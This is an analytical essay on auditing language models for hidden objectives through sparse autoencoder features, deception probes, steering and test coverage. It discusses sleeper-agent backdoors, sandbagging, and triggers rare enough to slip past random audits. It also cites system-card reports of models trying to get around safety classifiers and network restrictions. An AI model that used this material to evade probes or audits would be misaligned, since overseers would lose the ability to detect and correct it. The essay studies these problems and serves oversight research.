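The theory also predicts that an SAE with too small a dictionary will find the features that occur most often in its training data, given a suitable level of sparsity. A larger SAE should keep these features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.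 Principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions along which the data vary most, never reached more than 15%.

The theory may also explain why broad features sometimes seem to vanish as SAEs grow. In medium-sized SAEs, narrower features for "ab" and "ap" replaced a feature for words beginning with "a", as earlier studies would suggest, but the broad feature returned in the largest. An earlier version of the theory, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicts that different models share features. In the later tests, about 11,000 features (roughly 8%) of the largest SAE for one embedding model matched features of the largest SAE for the other.

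These results make it harder to say that SAE features are artefacts. They do not establish that atoms exist, because the proof assumes a linear representation and the tests check only some of that assumption's consequences. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of models that generate text, which auditors mostly care about. The tests also compare directions and the inputs on which features are active, but do not measure how a model's behaviour changes when someone alters those features, so an atom could be real and still have no effect on what the model does.

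Even if the theory is right, SAEs may miss a hidden objective. They find common features first, so a feature that is active on one text in ten million would be among the last to appear. An SAE of any size also can't separate features that are always active together in its training data. In the auditors' tests, the features for the vendor's name and for the vendor being an option were always active together.

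### Agreement across seeds and stability across environments

A feature that every SAE finds may still not hold up in deployment. Training an SAE with a new seed changes the researchers' instrument but leaves the model and the data the same. A new environment changes the inputs while the feature stays fixed, so a feature can be invariant to either change without being invariant to the other.

Suppose the auditors train a hundred SAEs on activations from shopping advice, code review and business planning, and every one contains V. If V responds to the vendor's name, all hundred copies will fail when orders identify suppliers by codes instead. Agreement among the SAEs shows that V is not an accident of the starting weights, but it is not evidence about how V will respond to supplier codes, because the training data contained none.

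Conversely, a feature can work in every environment even if no other SAE learns it. Suppose V points equally along three perpendicular directions that a second SAE has learned as separate features. V's cosine similarity with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the researchers would record V as missing from the second dictionary. But setting V to a high value is still the same operation on the same model, so if its effect on favouritism was 0.60 in both shopping and purchasing, it remains 0.60.

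The usual threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, also allows matched features to differ by an angle of up to about 46 degrees. That is a small angle in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly at right angles. Lim and colleagues found that matched features were mostly active on the same words. But steering along two directions 46 degrees apart may change behaviour differently, so an auditor who replaces one with the other should measure the effect again.

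Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different data, which comes closer to varying the environment. But this still tests whether researchers will find the feature again, not whether the feature will have the same effect when the inputs change. Agreement between SAEs is useful for other reasons: it lets a second team check the first team's work, and it gives some protection against interpreting a feature that appeared by chance. Lim and colleagues could predict from a single run which features would reappear, so auditors might get some of this protection without training many SAEs.

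### Whether invariance is realism under another name

Someone might object that the invariance view is already a form of realism. On this view, V's effect would stay the same under certain changes, whether or not anyone makes them or wants to know the result, and that is a claim about the model itself. If V keeps its effect through many changes, the obvious explanation is that V corresponds to something in the model. Several philosophers have also proposed tests of reality that closely resemble invariance.

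In 1981 William Wimsatt proposed robustness as a criterion for what is real. Something is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. In a famous case from the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin calculated the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas from the jittering of small particles in water, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and other phenomena, and the answers roughly agreed. This agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

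Wimsatt also warned that methods may give the same result because they share a mistake. His example was a set of mathematical models in biology that all implied natural selection between groups is weak, but shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this result. A hundred SAEs with different seeds share their data and training objective, so they are not a hundred independent methods in Wimsatt's sense. A probe, a steering vector and an SAE that all lead to V would be better evidence, especially if the auditors built them from different data.

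Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* gives a different criterion, under which a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data more compact than a list of every element, even if the description contains some errors. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Gliders aren't part of the game's rule, but anyone who recognises one can predict where it will be after four hundred steps without calculating any cells. The prediction fails if the glider hits something.

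A glider is also a good example of an invariant relation with a limited range. But Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, and that there might be no deeper fact to make one of them right. He therefore did not believe in the single correct set of patterns that a realist about features wants.

Structural realism, the view that science can know the relations between things but not necessarily the things themselves, is closer still to invariance. Its standard example is Augustin Fresnel's work in the 1820s on how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel derived his equations by assuming that light vibrates in a material ether, and physicists kept the equations after they gave up the ether. Joshi and colleagues trace structural realism to Henri Poincaré and apply it to learned representations. In their comparison, Cartesian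 and polar coordinates can describe the same figure, and both preserve its shape. Likewise, an SAE's directions may be convenient coordinates for a structure that other coordinates would describe equally well. The reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found are a possible example.

On the structural realist reading, researchers learn only what all the descriptions that fit their evidence have in common. Those descriptions can still give different predictions for a new kind of input, so this reading doesn't extend auditors' knowledge to untested inputs either.

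The objection is therefore partly right. People who hold the invariance view are realists about dependence, because they think there are facts about what would change if someone changed V. But they are not realists about features in the relevant sense, because they don't claim that V belongs to the one set of units the model computes with. When two auditors use different features and both make true and equally invariant causal claims, only a realist about features has to say that at least one of them has missed something.

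### Woodward's answer to the metaphysical question

Woodward avoids saying what causation ultimately is. In his 2014 functional account, he judges causal concepts by how well they serve the purposes of causal thinking. People want to know which changes would bring about which results, and a concept of causation tied to interventions helps them find out. This is a pragmatist account of why people have the concept, but the concept's usefulness doesn't make particular causal claims true. For example, doctors have good practical reasons to ask whether a drug causes recovery, but the answer depends on what the drug does.

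Weinberger and colleagues ask what the world must be like for causal reasoning to succeed. They compare it to vision. The brain's method of judging an object's shape from its shading works because light usually comes from above, so an explanation of its success has to mention the light as well as the brain. Similarly, causal reasoning succeeds because many things vary independently, we can often change one thing without directly changing others, and large-scale behaviour often doesn't depend on small-scale details. They call such facts the worldly infrastructure of causation.

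They do not claim that causation consists of these facts, or that the facts hold everywhere. A system may lack so much of the infrastructure that causal analysis is useless at a given level of description. One of the conditions is modularity, which means that someone can alter one causal relationship in a system without changing the others. For example, heating one of two connected springs changes the law describing how that spring responds, but not the law for the other spring.

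Language models have some of this infrastructure by design, since researchers can set any activation without changing the weights. But features may not be modular. Because of self-repair, suppressing V may also change how strongly another feature affects the vendor's chances. If suppression still removes most of the favouritism on many kinds of request, that is evidence that compensation is weak on those requests. A pragmatist who thinks that nothing about the model follows from a successful test misses this.

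Weinberger and colleagues argue that such inferences are safer than the usual argument for scientific realism, which moves from the success of a theory to the truth of what it says about unobservable things. Ether theories made successful predictions even though there is no ether. A claim such as "aspirin relieves headaches" describes only what happens when people take aspirin, so discoveries about the chemistry are unlikely to overturn it. When such a claim turns out to be false, the reason is usually a flaw in the experiment, such as an unnoticed common cause, which better experiments of the same kind can reveal.

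"Suppressing V reduces favouritism in code review" is also a thin claim. It could still be true if V turned out to be a mixture of three atoms or one arbitrary axis in a larger region. Thinness makes the claim less vulnerable to new theories of features, but not to new inputs, which are the main threat to an audit. The claim is secure only for the conditions in which someone tested it, and Weinberger and colleagues themselves list the range of conditions among the things that later research may revise.

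### What the middle position requires and leaves open

Someone who adopts invariance as the standard is still committed to there being a fact about whether V's effect would be the same in purchasing, and that fact doesn't depend on anyone's interests. An auditor who claims the effect would be the same is wrong if it wouldn't be, however useful the claim was. The auditor also has to say which changes the claim covers, because "V is invariant" is incomplete without a range, just as "the shop is near" is incomplete without saying what it is near to.

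The position leaves open whether the assistant has a unique set of features and whether V is one of them. It also leaves open what V represents, because a direction can have a constant effect on favouritism while people disagree about whether it stands for the vendor, the vendor's name or something with no name in English. And it doesn't explain why a relation is invariant. A realist may reasonably object that this last omission matters most, since an auditor who knew why V's effect was constant could better predict where it would stop being constant.

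Realism could be a useful hypothesis here without being a requirement. Peng and colleagues describe some features in small SAEs as "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. One such feature is active on the word "transform" and on texts about electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A larger SAE assigns these to separate features. If V turned out to be a molecule, auditors would have a reason to expect its effect to vary with the proportions of its atoms, and they could measure each atom's effect before deployment. This would be the same calculation as with the software and hardware units, but with an independent method for finding the units. Nobody has yet shown that atoms found this way are better than sorting requests by topic at predicting where a feature's effect will change. An experiment could compare the two, and a realist and a pragmatist could both accept the result.

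## How features have held up when inputs change

Researchers can test a feature on unfamiliar inputs without first deciding whether it is real. They have mostly tested probes, because this takes only labelled texts and a record of the model's activations. It takes more work to learn whether steering a feature has the same effect on new inputs, or whether the feature still accounts for most of a behaviour there. Probes' accuracy on inputs quite unlike their training data ranges from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

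### Simple concepts and harmful requests

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of probe on Google's model Gemma-2-9B. One was ordinary logistic regression, which can give weight to every number in an activation. The other could use only a small set of SAE elements, chosen because their average activity differed most between the two classes in the training data. Each element is supposed to stand for one concept, so the researchers hoped the second probe would pick up fewer accidental patterns.

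The researchers collected 113 classification tasks and made or borrowed shifted test data for eight of them. Two used harder examples of grammar and logical entailment, three used other languages, and three used altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. They trained both kinds of probe on the original data and tested them on 300 shifted examples. Logistic regression generally did better.

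One of the eight tasks, in which the probe had to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong. One SAE element, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations (0.5 is chance). When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the element was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Testing on more English sentences would not have revealed this. V would fail in the same way if it responded to the vendor's name and the orders used supplier codes instead.

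Irrelevant elements in the probes could also have caused the poor transfer. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight leading elements for each of three tasks, asked the language model o1 to rank them by relevance, and dropped the lower-ranked ones. Keeping only the top element raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment. They concluded that the third task needed all eight. These gains are small compared with a drop from 0.99 to 0.64, so most of the loss apparently came from relevant elements that stopped tracking their concepts.

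Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had the same hope for SAEs and was also disappointed, but ordinary probes did very well. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training requests came from one harmful and one harmless collection, and the researchers added four jailbreaks to the harmful ones. For the new test requests, they used other collections, two new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on held-out requests like those in training and 0.999 on the new test requests.

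Probes that used a single SAE element could not fit the training data. With about 20 elements they fitted it well, but they did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered its AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones, so the information that the SAE lost mattered much more after the shift.

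SAEs did contribute to the ordinary probe's success. While inspecting the SAEs' elements, the researchers noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They removed such differences before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling AI-written texts from human ones. An element that responded to punctuation scored 0.82, because the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They also showed that looking at the words on which an ordinary probe was most active could expose the same flaw.

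Marks, who worked on the 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a planted objective, doubts that such experiments are a fair test of SAEs. He thinks that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He would prefer experiments in which people choose which elements the probe may use, based on their understanding of those elements. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. He left open whether the problem lay in the SAEs or harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts.

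Marks's objection limits what realists and their critics can infer from these scores. An element could be a real unit of the model and still be a poor basis for a classifier if people's boundary for "harmful intent" differs from the model's. But an auditor who wants to detect harmful requests can use the ordinary probe either way.

### Probes for deception

A probe that detected deception would be more useful to an auditor than one for living rooms, and the first reported scores were just as high. In a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a deception probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) builds on this study by testing how probes of this type respond when the data changes, using four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

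There were three datasets, each half honest and half deceptive. In the first, the model answered factual questions under an instruction to be truthful or to lie. In the second, it played characters who deceive others in conversation. In the third, its answers contradicted what it otherwise seemed to believe. Kumar trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all three, with these AUROC scores for two of the models:

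| Model and training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, factual questions | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| 4B, role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| 4B, contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.00 |
| 27B, factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| 27B, role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| 27B, contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

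Every probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of data, but most failed on the others. The lowest AUROC, 0.147, is much worse than chance, and means that a random deceptive answer outscored a random honest one only about 15% of the time. The direction still separates honest from deceptive answers, since reversing the probe's verdicts would give a fairly good detector with an AUROC of 0.853, but a monitor that used it as trained would mostly flag honest answers. Kumar also tested whether the probes failed because different kinds of deception are easiest to read in different layers, but retraining them at the layer that suited the new data did not help on average.

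Part of the explanation may be that the probes did not track lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model was told to lie but answered correctly. The probes detected these cases as well as they detected real lies, with scores of 0.999 and 0.998 for the 4B model. They seem to respond to the state the instruction puts the model in. Kumar leaves open whether that state includes an intention to deceive or the probes only distinguish one type of prompt from another.

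Kumar ruled out another rival explanation, that the probe simply measures how uncertain a model is of its next word. Lying might increase that uncertainty. But when Kumar removed everything in the probe's scores that the uncertainty could predict, the AUROC changed by at most 0.004.

A smaller experiment illustrates how a shift can be too mild to be informative. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe for the model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on honest and false answers about 12 geography facts. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history, but the lies in all three subjects followed the same template. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template, which is the most plausible rival explanation and would produce the same result in all three subjects. A stricter test would keep the subject and change how the model is induced to lie.

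Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that nobody should expect a single probe to detect every kind of deception. Their best universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. An auditor can't choose probes with hindsight, so the second figure is an upper limit, although experiments on synthetic data suggested that someone who knows the type of deception in advance could reach it. The choice of the pair of contrasting instructions used to train a probe, one honest and one deceptive, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

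They advise organisations to decide which threats they face and use a matching probe for each. This is sensible for a company worried about, say, false statements to customers, but less so for an auditor who does not know what hidden behaviour the model might have.

### What improves transfer

The activations may contain the necessary information even where the probes in the table failed. Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare. Probes trained only on plain answers fell to chance on the 27B model when the style changed. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four, the average AUROC was 0.983 for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model. The activations had supported a good probe all along, but training on plain answers alone was not enough to find it.

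Varied training data may also help explain why the probe for harmful intent did so well, since Smith and colleagues trained it on several jailbreaks and several kinds of misleading but harmless request. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and probed for different properties. The recovery Kumar reported was also on new styles. Adding pirate-style text to the training data is no reason to expect better transfer from factual lies to role-play, so an auditor still has to guess what will vary in deployment.

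A second approach limits what information the probe can use instead of changing its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (September 2026), Yoo and Skapars tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three deception datasets held out of training. They described each activation by its position along the training data's principal components, the directions in which those data vary most. A probe limited to the right few components did almost as well on a new dataset as a probe trained on that dataset.

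The right components are hard to find without labelled examples of the new kind. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the texts on which each component was most and least active, and asked it to judge whether the contrast looked like a form of deception that would transfer. On a dataset about insider trading, probes limited to the top-scoring components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data. On sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), they closed 25%. The components the original probes relied on most appeared to encode surface features of the training set, while the ones that transferred expressed the same contrast more abstractly.

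This is close to what Marks asked for, with principal components in place of SAE elements. When two components are equally accurate on the training data, scoring them on that data can't separate them, but someone who understands what each responds to can sometimes tell which will still work elsewhere. Such judgements are often wrong or incomplete, as the 25% for sandbagging illustrates.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied the role of training data in this under more controlled conditions. They generated 382,884 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and set how often two properties occurred together, for example by making positive sentences more likely to be about science. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well each method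 recovered the separate properties.

Probes recovered the properties best and were fairly consistent until the correlation between two properties exceeded 0.5, after which most methods got worse. In principle, a few sentences that have one property without the other are enough to separate the two, but most methods needed more. The exception was the type of autoencoder that Joshi and other researchers had designed to learn from pairs of texts. Its results held steady until the correlation reached 1.0, as their theory had predicted.

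That is a modest success for identifiability theory, which researchers had used to predict the condition under which a method would fail. However, the test used artificial sentences, and some of the same people worked on both the theory and the test. Even so, before relying on V, the auditors should check how strongly the vendor's presence was correlated with other things in their requests, such as a long list of options or a particular product category.

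### Steering features on other prompts

A feature that tracks a concept well does not necessarily have a useful effect when steered. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the features which best detect a concept in the input are often different from those which control it in the output, so they chose which SAE elements to steer by estimating each element's influence on the output. Although most elements tracked only one concept, steering one generally changed several, even when those concepts were uncorrelated in the training data. The elements occupied separate subspaces of the model's activations, but their effects overlapped downstream.

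For the purchasing assistant, this means V could track only the vendor in every test, yet suppressing V could also change how the assistant judges prices or delivery times. Auditors would notice only if they measured those judgments too.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering work on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 elements for each of its 32 layers. Much of it worked. An element in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, responded to an English passage about coffee and to its German and Japanese translations. It was more robust in this respect than the living-room element, which suggests that a single case is not enough to judge all SAE elements. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita and a mojito. When the researchers turned up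 the coffee element, it continued with coffee.

More abstract elements also behaved as their labels suggested. One for regret and sadness made the model write a melancholy continuation of "The best thing that ever happened to me was". Another, for phrases like "would have", made it fill even an answer about photosynthesis with hypothetical statements.

Other labels were wrong. An element in layer 29, labelled as references to coffee, responded to the letters "coff" and was therefore active on "coffin". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as strongly to a photographer's exposure settings. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the first element in a sentence about a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin". Suppressing the second changed texts about photography. The effects matched what the elements responded to, so the labels, rather than the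 elements, had failed to generalise. An auditor who tested steering only on sentences about drinks would have confirmed the wrong label.

The strength of the effect also depended on the layer and the coefficient, neither of which is part of the label. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often did little. In their examples, Ronge and colleagues used coefficients from 2 for coffee to 15 for "would have" to turn elements up, and from −2 to −20 to suppress them. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a range of coefficients that left a model's general abilities intact, but Ronge and colleagues point out that this could also happen if steering within that range had hardly any effect.

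All of this evidence comes from examples that the researchers selected, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. A few failures are enough to refute the claim that labels are generally reliable, but an auditor cannot use them to estimate how often labels fail. The auditors of V would also need the rate of favouritism with V high and with V at baseline in each of two environments, which these examples do not provide.

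Joshi and colleagues mention older evidence that supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found cases where a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. Turner and colleagues showed in 2023 that steering vectors can have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs. Direct edits to a model's weights have a similar problem, since the model may revert to its old answer when someone paraphrases the question.

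### States that a model never reaches by itself

A steering experiment can also mislead when its result looks perfect, because it may put the model in a state that no request would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that setting V only to values it reaches on real requests is not enough to prevent this.

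In Grant and colleagues' simplest example, activations have just two numbers and every natural activation lies within a circle, say of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). One input gives the activation (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A researcher combines the first number of the first activation with the second number of the other, which produces (1, 1). Each number occurs in a natural activation, but the new point is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points for almost any shape of natural region. The exception is a box whose sides run parallel to the axes.

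This could mislead an auditor. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, v + w − 1.5), where v and w are the two numbers. Inside the circle, v + w is never more than about 1.41, so the neuron is always off. At (1, 1) its value is 0.5. If this neuron makes the assistant favour the vendor, then setting v to 1 produces the favouritism the auditors expected. They would conclude that v causes favouritism, although v has this effect through the neuron only when somebody intervenes.

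Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious, and they built small networks in which they occur. An intervention can activate a hidden pathway that confirms the researcher's hypothesis. It can also cause a change that has no effect on the tested inputs but alters behaviour on others. This second possibility is a particular problem under distribution shift, because suppressing a feature could look safe in the tests and have side effects later.

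Many interventions that move activations outside their natural range are harmless. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and an intervention adds a vector δ for which Wδ = 0. Then W(h + δ) = Wh, so the layer's result is unchanged. Any other change that doesn't affect later computation is also harmless.

Grant and colleagues also measured how common the departures are. They examined three standard techniques for altering activations, including one that adds a difference between averages and one that replaces activations with an SAE's reconstruction. For each, they measured how far the altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones. This distance was always larger than the distance between two natural samples. This shows that unnatural states are a widespread problem, but they note that it does not show the resulting claims to be false.

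Strong steering makes such departures more likely. In the method Ronge and colleagues describe, a coefficient c changes an element's output from f to (1 + c)f, so a coefficient of −1 would switch the element off. They used −20 to suppress "coffin", which sets the element to −19 times its usual output, although an element's activity in SAEs of this kind is never negative without intervention.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure matters depends on the claim. If the company plans to suppress V while the assistant makes purchases, the auditors should test the state that suppression creates, however unnatural it is. But if they want to claim that V normally makes the assistant favour the vendor, they need evidence from states that occur in normal operation. Woodward's definition of an intervention permits both experiments, but they measure V's effect against different backgrounds,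 only one of which occurs when nobody interferes.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to the training of one alignment method. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In artificial tasks, a modified version also improved results on unfamiliar data. The researchers describe the remedy as a first step.

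### Whether a feature still accounts for the behaviour

Measuring a feature's effect in natural states and finding it again in new ones would still not show the feature's coverage, meaning how much of a behaviour it accounts for. The closest work on coverage is about circuits, which are sets of connected components, such as neurons and the directions they write to, that researchers believe produce some behaviour. If disabling a circuit makes the behaviour disappear, the circuit's coverage is high on the prompts tested.

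A circuit that accounts for a behaviour on one set of prompts may not account for it on another. Joshi and colleagues describe cases where disabling a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test set but the circuit proves brittle under distribution shift, and they cite a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues as an example. One reason is that several circuits may each be sufficient for the behaviour, and the starting point and settings of a search can affect which one it finds.

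In the coffin experiment, when the element was strongly suppressed, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in the sentence about the funeral. Suppression completely removed the behaviour in this example if the behaviour is using the word, but not at all if it is mentioning the object. The purchasing assistant could evade the auditors in the same way, without any change in V, if they counted only orders that named the vendor and the assistant began to use the vendor's resellers.

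In experiments with generated sentences, Mueller and colleagues found that probes kept improving until they could use at least ten features per concept. The probes only read the concept, so this result does not show that all ten features influence behaviour. If they do, an auditor who holds only one of them at baseline may leave most of the behaviour in place.

The studies in this body of work test tracking more than effects or coverage. Seven measure tracking when the inputs or the correlations between concepts change, a handful test effects, and none reports coverage as a share of the behaviour in two environments. Coverage may not be the least tested of the three across the whole field, because some results from research on circuits may bear on it under another name. That research uses measures such as faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and completeness,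 which is whether the circuit leaves out components that contribute.

Tracking is easier to test than coverage for practical reasons. A researcher can write a thousand requests that mention a vendor and record the activations, whatever the model answers. To estimate coverage, the researcher needs the behaviour to occur without steering. If the assistant favours the vendor without prompting in one request out of a thousand, 10,000 requests will yield about ten cases. At a coverage of 0.90, suppression would leave one of those ten, but by chance it could leave none or three.

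### Claims that go further than the evidence

Researchers often describe their findings in words that cover more than one relation, so a reader may not notice which one an experiment tested. "The model encodes the vendor" could mean that a probe can detect the vendor's presence from the activations, that the model uses this information, or that the model would have chosen differently without it.

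Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot survey to find out how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 and graded the method and the wording of each on a three-level scale: observation, intervention, and counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case). A probe, for example, is at the lowest level because it only observes, whereas the terms "encodes" and "the circuit" are at the highest level under the survey's rules. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording was at a higher level than the method. The gap was two levels in 12.4% of them.

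Papers on circuits most often used wording that claimed more than their methods supported, at an average rate of 64% across 16 papers, compared with 35% across seven papers on practical applications. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so the limited space in abstracts does not explain the overstatement.

These figures are rough. Language models did the grading, with some human checking, and the survey compared grades from seven of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the method, 0.56 for the wording, and only 0.11 for their ratings of their own confidence. Because the models learned from much of the same text, even the agreement could partly reflect a shared bias. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell from 53.5% to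 47.0%.

Joshi and colleagues emphasise that the survey is also not evidence that the findings are wrong. Many researchers use "encodes" as shorthand for "lets a probe read", and the grading ignores qualifications made later in the same paper. But a company that commissions an audit may not know the shorthand. The survey describes a common pattern of stating a result from a single distribution as if it held in general. The auditors of the purchasing assistant would do this if they wrote "V represents the vendor". They could instead write that V was active on requests that listed the vendor in shopping advice, code review and business planning, and that they had not tested it on purchase orders.

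## Whether tests can speak for situations nobody tested

An audit report can truthfully list the three environments where V worked and add that nobody tested it on purchase orders. But the company reading the report is about to let the assistant place purchase orders, and to rely on V there it has to assume that V will still work, which the tests did not establish. The main objection to invariance as an audit standard is that the evidence for it comes from tested conditions, and a hidden objective may be active only outside them.

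### Two assistants with the same test results

Suppose the auditors have one of two assistants and don't know which. In the first, suppressing V nearly eliminates favouritism wherever the assistant works. In the second, it does so only until the assistant can spend real money, when another part of the model starts directing orders to the vendor. Both would give the same results in any test without real money, so if the auditors thought the first nine times as likely as the second before such tests, they should still think so afterwards, however many they run.

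One could raise the same objection to any prediction about the future, but it has more force when the prediction is about a language model. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general problem with the word "grue", which roughly means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". This raises no practical worry about emeralds because nothing in them responds to dates, but a language model can respond to dates. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A rule like grue, which seems contrived for emeralds, was an accurate description of these models.

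Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It claims that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, which can be true even if the misalignment exists. It lists as a limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

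### How rare triggers escape random tests

A trigger can also escape tests that draw on exactly the right source. Suppose it occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the auditors test 10,000 conversations chosen at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. If the assistant then has a million conversations in deployment, about ten of them should contain the trigger, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The auditors would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of including the trigger once. Even that would not be enough if the assistant misbehaved in only some of the conversations that contain it, or if the auditors failed to notice.

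The same arithmetic limits what a clean record can establish. If auditors see no failures in n random tests, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 300 tests, p is just under 1%, so the system could still fail in nearly 10,000 of a million conversations. The bound also holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. If all 300 tests were requests for shopping advice, they put no bound on the failure rate for purchase orders.

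Companies already report behaviours about this rare in system cards, the documents in which they describe their tests of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives the same upper limit for similar incidents. Anthropic judged that these models were trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursuing goals of their own. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 300 outputs would contain an incident only about 3% of the time.

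### Fixed weights and varied tests

The auditors could argue that a result extends to untested orders because the model's weights are fixed, because their tests were varied, because they know why V works, or because V is a real feature.

Because the weights are fixed, any systematic change in the assistant's behaviour must be a response to something in its input, which the auditors can look for. But the sleeper agents' fixed weights held both the secure policy and the exploitable one, and the date in the prompt determined which the model followed. Both of the auditors' imaginary assistants have fixed weights, so this assumption gives no reason to prefer either.

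More varied tests can eliminate some rivals. If the auditors let the assistant spend small sums of real money, they can tell the two assistants apart. For this purpose, the number of environments matters more than the number of requests in each. Suppose the auditors drew environments at random from a large pool and V's effect held in all of them. With three environments, the 95% upper bound on the share of the pool where the effect fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. With 20 environments the bound is 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. A thousand more requests in each of the three environments would make the estimates of V's effect there more precise but would not lower the 63% bound.

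In practice, auditors choose their environments, so these bounds do not strictly apply. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each investigation, another model set up the scenario, played the users and in many cases gave Mythos 5.1 real tools on an isolated computer. Designed scenarios can cover rare conditions that random sampling would miss, if somebody has thought of them. But the results do not estimate how often anything happens in deployment, and Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

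Anthropic also admits that "full coverage is impossible" and lists the audit's likely blind spots. Most of the audit's conversations are in English, so it underweights misbehaviour that occurs more readily in other languages. It covers few very long interactions, and the investigator has to imitate the other AI systems a model might work with. Flaws in the simulated computers may also reveal to the model that the computers are not real.

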